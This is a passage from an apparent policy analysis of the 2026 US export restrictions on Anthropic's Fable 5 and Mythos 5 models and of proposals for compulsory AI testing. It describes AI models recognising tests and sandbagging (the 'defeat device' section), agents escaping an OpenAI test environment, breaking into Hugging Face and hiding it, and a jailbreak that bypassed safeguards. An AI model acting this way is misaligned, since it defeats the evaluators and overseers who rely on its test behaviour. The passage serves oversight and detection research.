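Officials had also wanted to restrict Anthropic before the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report therefore explains the timing of the order better than why officials wanted one.

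### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often. At launch, the safeguards together interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic has not said how much that figure rose. CAISI tested the improved safeguards, although the published description of its agreements includes no commitment to retest after a repair.

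Commerce Secretary Lutnick restored Mythos 5 first, for approved organisations listed in an annex to his letter of 26 June. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress". Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

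Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and supply computing power. These commitments may be the most lasting result of the affair for CAISI.

None of these changes clearly addresses the danger named in the original order. A better classifier makes it harder for a Chinese intelligence officer to misuse Fable 5, but it doesn't identify the officer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly regarding foreign nationals' access. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted a public statement in which Lutnick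 referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but didn't give its findings.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two and probably high on ease of finding, since it amounted to an ordinary request. A shared scale would not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about the facts needed to score the technique, but it might have led them to argue about the same questions.

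### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

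Both powers exist, but the department used them in new ways. For the first time, it treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

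The order's scope was also new. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign national. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the procedure too. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences, but this didn't answer the members' question about the act.

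### What the government did not publish

The department did not release the original order. Harvard Law Review notes that Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received the order. Before then, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to infer the order's legal basis from news reports.

The House members' letter asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the agencies or contractors that had prepared them. It also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The models became available again without public answers to these questions. CAISI's reports on the safeguards are not public either, and Spencer Fane points out that the final letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and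 gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

Some secrecy was reasonable while the bypass still worked, but it is harder to justify after Anthropic blocked the technique and described it publicly. Other developers could have used the evaluation to learn what might get their own models withdrawn. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409, but they don't know what result would lead the bureau to use them.

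### What system cards and institutes disclose

Most readers learn about a government test from the developer's system card. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards, its conduct, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. It has no section on CAISI's work, although Anthropic says it worked with the American government on testing the safeguards before launch. Someone who read only the table of contents would therefore think UK AISI had done nearly all the government testing.

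The card's summary names METR as an outside tester but mentions neither government institute. It concludes that breaking the hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", while the launch announcement gives a more specific warning about UK AISI's progress.

Three months later, Anthropic again named METR in the summary of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's July incident fits that description, as do three that Anthropic had reported itself. A government test may therefore have contributed to the higher risk rating, but only because the test went wrong. Anthropic still released the models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI's exclusion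 from the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in Whitehall.

System cards also limit what outsiders can check, and readers who want to check more need the testers' own reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the June card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how the models perform.

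UK AISI publishes some of its findings, but its report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after the launch, so the public had to rely on OpenAI for information about the findings until then.

CAISI publishes far less about American models than about Chinese ones. Its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is public only as two words in a company's announcement, with no scores, methods or dates. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST published a chart showing how many test flaws the model could exploit at each stage of an attack. A company choosing between an American and a Chinese model can therefore read the government's evidence only on the Chinese one.

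On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its findings again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Published findings would help show whether government tests affect releases. A developer that postponed a launch after a bad report from CAISI or UK AISI would have little reason to announce it, and the institute might not be free to. Some delays may therefore have gone unreported, and the published cases can't show how many.

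## Lessons from testing aircraft, drugs, vehicles and nuclear plants

The Fable 5 dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had published what result would justify withdrawing a model. Regulators of older industries have had decades to work out such rules, and people arguing about AI often cite them. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process that would allow the release of risky new models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants a similar approval system (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, October 2026).

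The table shows American practice, with Europe added for cars.

| | Drugs | Airliners | Cars | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The maker | The maker, with some of its staff checking results for the regulator | US: the maker. Europe: usually an accredited laboratory | The company and its suppliers, with official inspections |
| Who pays | The maker, including a review fee | The maker for tests, the public for the regulator | The maker | The company, including most of the regulator's costs |
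| Evidence | Usually two well-controlled trials | Proof that the design meets each agreed requirement | Fixed tests of safety and emissions | Safety analysis of the design, site and operator |
| Who can stop release | The drug regulator | The aviation regulator | US: nobody for crash safety, the environmental regulator for emissions. Europe: a national authority | The nuclear regulator |
| How long | Years of trials, then a review of six or 10 months | About five years for the 737 MAX | US: no wait for crash safety. Europe: varies | About four years for a recent licence |
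| After release | Side-effect reports, new warnings, withdrawals | Incident reports, repairs, groundings | Spot checks and recalls | Inspectors based at the plant |

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, recounts that Congress responded by requiring companies, from 1938, to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had 60 days to object.

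Companies now usually test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands more. The FDA generally expects at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The limited releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 looked a little like staged trials, except that nobody announced what results from early users were needed before a wider release.

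By the early 1990s, patients and companies were complaining that FDA reviews took too long. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies for reviews and set deadlines in return. Executive Order 14409 also set a deadline, but didn't provide money to meet it. The FDA now charges $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, puts the fee programme's base revenue for the 2027 fiscal year at about $1.5 billion, roughly 100 times CAISI's working budget.

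Review deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of almost 12. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also found that review times largely reflected the FDA's goals.

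Researchers disagree about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In a study of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues found that those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. If 5% of other drugs got such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

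In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study omitted obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors. With corrected data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli worked at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. Safety withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs could change that ratio a lot. The evidence that deadlines cause bunching is much stronger than the evidence that they cause harm.

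Other researchers worry about the fees themselves. The fees covered 80% of spending on drug reviewers' salaries in 2018, according to Advisory Board's (2020) summary of *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). Jonathan Darrow, who led the study, saw the FDA's evidence requirements gradually weaken. But a company can't reduce its fee after an unfavourable decision, so this arrangement is safer than relying on computing credits that a developer chooses to donate.

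The most useful lesson for AI is about what happens when a regulator misses its deadline. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval, so a missed deadline embarrasses the agency and can cost it money but doesn't put the drug on sale. The American scheme for AI is closer to the 1938 rule, because a developer can release its model after 30 days even if the testers haven't finished. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Even without new powers, an institute could list its unfinished tests in every report, so that nobody assumes the tests found no problems just because the testing period has ended.

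### Aircraft

To certify a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the maker first agree on the requirements and how to show that the aircraft meets each one. *Certified Safe* bases its AI proposal on this process and points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. In January 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people, though faulty aircraft design didn't cause it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says regulation and international safety protocols contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Better engines, radar and flight simulators also helped, so this figure doesn't show how much certification achieved.

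The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so it authorises some of each aircraft maker's employees to check compliance on its behalf. This worked well enough for a long time, but two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had received only fragmented information about MCAS. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key certification documents did not fully reflect the change. The following year, a House committee found that Boeing had withheld important information and that its employees who did checks for the FAA had conflicts of interest. Congress then barred the FAA from delegating checks on critical design features until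 it had reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

Delegation is hard to avoid, and AI developers already do most of their own testing. The lesson for AI institutes is to keep control of the unfamiliar parts and insist on hearing about late changes. Before launch, a developer could give testers a written list of every change since the version they tested. A new colour scheme wouldn't matter, but extra training in hacking would justify repeating the hacking tests.

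Aviation also has investigators who are separate from the regulator, and rules that encourage people to report mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to bring both to the EU's AI Act, partly by separating incident reporting from liability. Separate investigators would have been useful after UK AISI's July incident, when the institute had to investigate its own tests, though it let METR see the transcripts.

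### Vehicles

American carmakers themselves certify that a new model meets federal crash-safety rules. Officials buy cars from dealers to check compliance, and can order a recall. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale, and its approval is valid throughout the EU. The United States also requires approval before sale for emissions, in the form of a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen therefore needed official approval for its diesel cars in both the United States and Europe, and for years it obtained that approval by cheating on emissions tests.

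Laboratories measured emissions by running a car on rollers through a known sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected signs of this test, such as how the steering moved, and made the engine run more cleanly. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts how researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by measuring exhaust while driving. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

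Engineers call such software a "defeat device". Ferrara applies the term to AI when three things are present: a way to detect a test, a hidden change in behaviour, and a better result in the test than in ordinary use. If φ is the score on the test's stated criterion, and E its average, the last condition is

E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a test but only 80% of those from ordinary users. A report based only on the test would badly overstate the model's safety. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) also fits the definition, because a low score is the favourable result in a test of dangerous abilities.

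A developer can submit a version for testing that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it briefly came second. The version people could download was different. The ranking's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules.

But a model can also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experiment in which a safety test was supposed to eliminate simulated organisms that copied themselves too quickly. The organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test. UK AISI found in its simulations that current language models can often recognise tests too. Learned behaviour is harder to investigate than the cheating in Volkswagen's cars, because an inspector can't find it by looking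 for code that an engineer wrote.

Testers should therefore compare test results with ordinary use. The cheapest way is to buy an ordinary account after release and repeat some of the tests, just as American officials buy cars from dealers. This would reveal a substituted model, but not one that recognises the test questions. To detect the latter, Ferrara proposes changing one kind of clue at a time, such as the wording, the apparent identity of the user, or signs of monitoring, to see which ones affect the model's behaviour. This is a research proposal without experimental results. The method also can't fully replace a road test, because a model has no ordinary users to observe before release.

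### Nuclear plants

Companies in the United States used to need one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to run it, and they had spent most of the money by the time they applied for the second. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never supplied power commercially, largely because state and local officials would not accept an evacuation plan. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both licences at once.

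The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finishing in 2012. The first reactor started commercial operation in 2023, about seven years late. Construction problems and the reactor supplier's bankruptcy caused much more of that delay than the licence review did, so Vogtle is a poor example of regulators holding up a finished product. Delay from any cause is expensive, because a company that has borrowed $10 billion at 6% interest pays $600 million a year before it sells any electricity.

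The NRC has also based inspectors at operating plants since the late 1970s. They watch ordinary maintenance and talk to staff, so they can notice problems that a company might not mention in a formal report. The NRC moves them periodically so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

The lesson for AI is that testers should get involved before a model is finished, while it is still easy to change, and stay involved. UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025 came fairly close, and *Certified Safe* proposes estimating a model's abilities at several points during training. An institute could also place a tester inside each large developer. CAISI would struggle to spare the people, but even one person who knew the release schedule could help it avoid five-day tests.

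### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug regulators can usually agree on what a trial should measure, such as whether patients live longer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that AI evaluators agree much less on what to measure, and that testing before release is harder because models' abilities change so quickly. *Certified Safe* lists the same problem among the main obstacles to its proposal. A government could copy the FAA's paperwork in a few months, but someone would still have to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model and invent a reliable experiment for each.

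A pill also stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools overnight. Such changes can make an old test result useless, but they let developers fix problems much faster. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards in less than three weeks.

Monitoring drugs after release is much slower. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs later had at least one safety action, mostly new warnings. The median wait for the first was 2.2 years. By then, an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times.

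AI models also have a wider range of uses than drugs. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, although doctors may prescribe it for others. The same AI model might write software, discuss someone's illness and help plan a burglary. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) uses aviation, drug and financial-audit rules to argue for outside oversight of AI, and criticizes Anthropic's Project Glasswing for leaving out specialists in medicine and human development. Including them would help, but no panel could cover everything people do with a chatbot.

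AI models can be copied, which weakens the comparison with physical products most when a model's weights are public. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect a poisonous medicine, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Inspectors could not recover every copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. A closed model is easier to withdraw than any drug, but its developer can use it internally before release. An airliner, by contrast, cannot carry paying passengers until the FAA has certified it.

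*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and treaties rather than power plants. Critics of the analogy say that AI has far more uses, is harder to detect, and involves more private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies would not work for AI.

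Procedures from other regulated industries may be easier to borrow than their technical standards. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed and a poor fit for fast-moving AI. But he thinks the treatment of Fable 5 was worse, because a formal system set up by Congress would at least have required officials to give public reasons and allow an appeal. Officials could have done both without first agreeing on what makes a model safe.

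## Whether access should be compulsory and able to delay release

People who call for "mandatory testing" may mean any of three powers. An access power lets officials compel a developer to share a model or information about it. A testing requirement obliges developers to have each new model tested before release, but doesn't make release depend on the result. A blocking power lets the state delay or forbid release. A government can have one of these powers without the others, and an argument against one may not apply to the rest. For example, someone who thinks the tests are too unreliable to justify blocking a release can still want officials to have access to the model.

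| | Demand access | Require a test before release | Block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No | No |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Developers must test their own models | Yes, but it does not approve releases in advance |
| California | No | Developers must report on their own assessments | No |
| China's internet regulator | Yes | Yes, mostly for content | Yes, for public services in China |

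### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, or if officials need to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

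These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' own duties began. The AI Office doesn't yet seem to have publicly used them to evaluate a model or fine a developer. The Act doesn't make developers wait for an official test before they launch.

In the United States, the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out mandatory licensing doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or an agency from using an older one. The Commerce Department used one to force Fable 5 offline ten days after the order. According to the Federal Register text, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the clause.

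California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, now wants to go further than either law. In November he presented an expert panel's recommendations and promoted a "kill switch" for dangerous releases, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

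The most prominent of several proposals before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan had also proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). If a federal law overrode state laws without including the power to block releases, California might be unable to create its own.

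Another proposal, a House bill from June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It also proposes placing independent examiners inside the developers, and compares them to the Pentagon staff who monitor production inside weapons factories.

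### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic supports a narrow statutory power to block unsafe releases. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

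Independent evaluators would register with the department, test the models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

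Many safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, considered it worse than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

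On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on using new models to build their successors, and the overall pace of AI development. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. That is hard to reconcile with the October draft, though it fits the company's promise to revise that draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in the mostly critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about the federal minimum.

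### Britain's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. The government had not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, but that power mainly concerns illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it.

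Pressure for a law grew after several incidents over the summer. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published by UK Parliament. Members of the House of Lords had just called for a power to shut down dangerous systems, according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In a reply to another committee, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

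That committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its report on 18 November. The report lists access to models, evidence of safety before release, and the power to restrict or halt deployment as separate gaps, distinguishing them more clearly than most of the debate does. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. It praises UK AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It thinks ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable.

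UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the committee member who questioned him published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors warned about the limits of current safety techniques. They also said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. In the passages Burnham read, they didn't ask for legal powers.

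Burnham then set out four principles. People should stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and might be "embedded within the AI labs". AI should be a force for good, with models in the hands of people who will use them well.

The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), leaves out the idea of experts inside the companies. It says the government is "offering" companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, but it announces no power to demand a model or stop a launch. It also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers but won't make developers submit models. Burnham's principles are compatible with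 a compulsory system, but he has not yet proposed one. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

### The case for each approach

The Trump administration supports voluntary access, and the British government still relies on it. The best argument for it is that cooperation can give testers help that is hard to compel. Even if a court ordered a company to hand over a model, it couldn't order the engineers to point out the weak spots. OpenAI's weekly meetings with UK AISI in 2025 helped both sides find and fix jailbreaks. The company would probably have been more guarded, and sent lawyers to those meetings, if every finding could have stopped a launch.

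Voluntary access fails when a developer doesn't want to cooperate, or when another government asks it not to, as the 17-day British interruption showed. The developers that most need outside testing may be the least likely to volunteer.

Compulsory testing without a veto would fix part of this. Obernolte comes closest to this position, describing the FRONTIER Act in terms of transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, although Hashim's comparison implies that the bill leaves more room for blocking releases than Anthropic's draft does. Every large developer would have to accept the same tests, so a careful company would not lose time to a careless rival. Customers, insurers and courts could use the results, and a false alarm would not by itself keep a good product off the market. But if testers found something very dangerous and the developer launched anyway, officials would know about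 the danger and have no proper power to act on it, so they might misuse a different power.

Newsom, Geoffrey Hinton and the peers who want a kill switch all support a power to block release. Hinton proposes FDA-style approval, and Anthropic supports a blocking power within narrow limits. The Commons committee wants ministers to be able to restrict or halt deployment. The strongest argument for such a power is that some harms cannot be reversed. A company can pay compensation for a data leak, but no payment can undo a pandemic, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims.

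### Are the tests reliable enough?

An imperfect test can justify a short delay. Suppose five of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release as they are, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 acceptable ones, so only about a third of the flagged models will be dangerous.

That would be a poor basis for a ban, but it could be a good reason to wait two weeks for a second test. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first, about 81% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, because institutes share methods and blind spots. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a law should require more evidence for a long delay than for a short one.

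A model that takes over a test network in every run clearly has that ability, even if the real-world danger is uncertain. Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, so a rule that lets officials act on a demonstrated danger has a firmer scientific basis than one that makes developers prove their models safe. If UK AISI's directors are right that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, a strict requirement to prove safety would amount to a ban on those systems, and people who want such a ban should argue for it openly.

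### Could the state keep up?

If an institute has enough staff to test two models at once and each test takes 30 days, it will finish testing the last of five models that arrive together on day 90. Such a queue is quite likely, given how close together launches were in September 2026. The institute can skip a model under a voluntary system, but under a compulsory one, either the developer has to wait or the law has to allow the launch of an untested model.

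In May, Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that have to respond. More money would help a little. The latest British Budget set aside another £500 million, but that also has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, as well as frontier AI testing. CAISI's budget is far too small for a compulsory system.

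Licensed private evaluators could do the routine work, and developers could pay for it through a public fund so that they don't choose their own evaluators. The state would run the tests that need secret information. It would still need enough officials to notice when an evaluator does a bad job.

### Would politicians abuse the power?

A government could use the power to block releases to punish a company it dislikes, or threaten to use it to win favours. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon months before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and people will probably always argue about whether the quarrel influenced the order.

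The case also weakens the usual conclusion that governments should have no such power. The department stopped the model without any law on AI testing, and a statute with a clear standard could have restrained the department. But the statute would have to replace the older powers, because otherwise an official who couldn't meet its standard could use export controls instead.

Anthropic's draft bars every agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and the department must act through a court. Much of the disagreement over the draft is about whether it would be worse for the government to fail to stop a dangerous model in time, as critics fear, or to stop a safe one for bad reasons, which the draft seems designed to prevent.

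In Britain, the Commons committee's preference for decisions by accountable ministers has a similar weakness. Ministers should set the level of acceptable risk, because that is a political judgement, but deciding whether a particular model exceeds it is better left to an official they can't easily dismiss.

### Would a delay help foreign rivals?

UK AISI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are about four to seven months behind in hacking. A 30-day delay is between a seventh and a quarter of that lag, but the developer can keep improving the model or training the next one during the delay, so most of the cost is lost sales. Chinese developers also have to register their chatbots before release.

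Limits on a developer's own use of its model would burden the developer more. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave its researchers using the previous one about half the time, and a 14-day wait about 8% of the time. Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

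Amodei accepts some slowing but rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long safety research will take, which can't be determined by testing current models.

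The argument about China is a weak objection to an ordinary release delay of a few weeks, but a much stronger one to a long, unilateral restriction on research.

### Open weights and internal models

A law based on release has the least effect on two kinds of model that worry testers a lot. One is open-weight models. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so stricter checks beforehand are justified, and the Commons committee lists the lack of safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap. But the committee also notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Britain could penalise a Chinese company's business in Britain but could not stop a criminal from downloading the weights elsewhere. A domestic rule on open weights would therefore mostly bind domestic developers, which makes an international agreement more valuable for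 open weights than for closed models.

A model may be dangerous before any release, while the company is using it only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a developer's own evaluation, so a government test in the month before launch would have come too late. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

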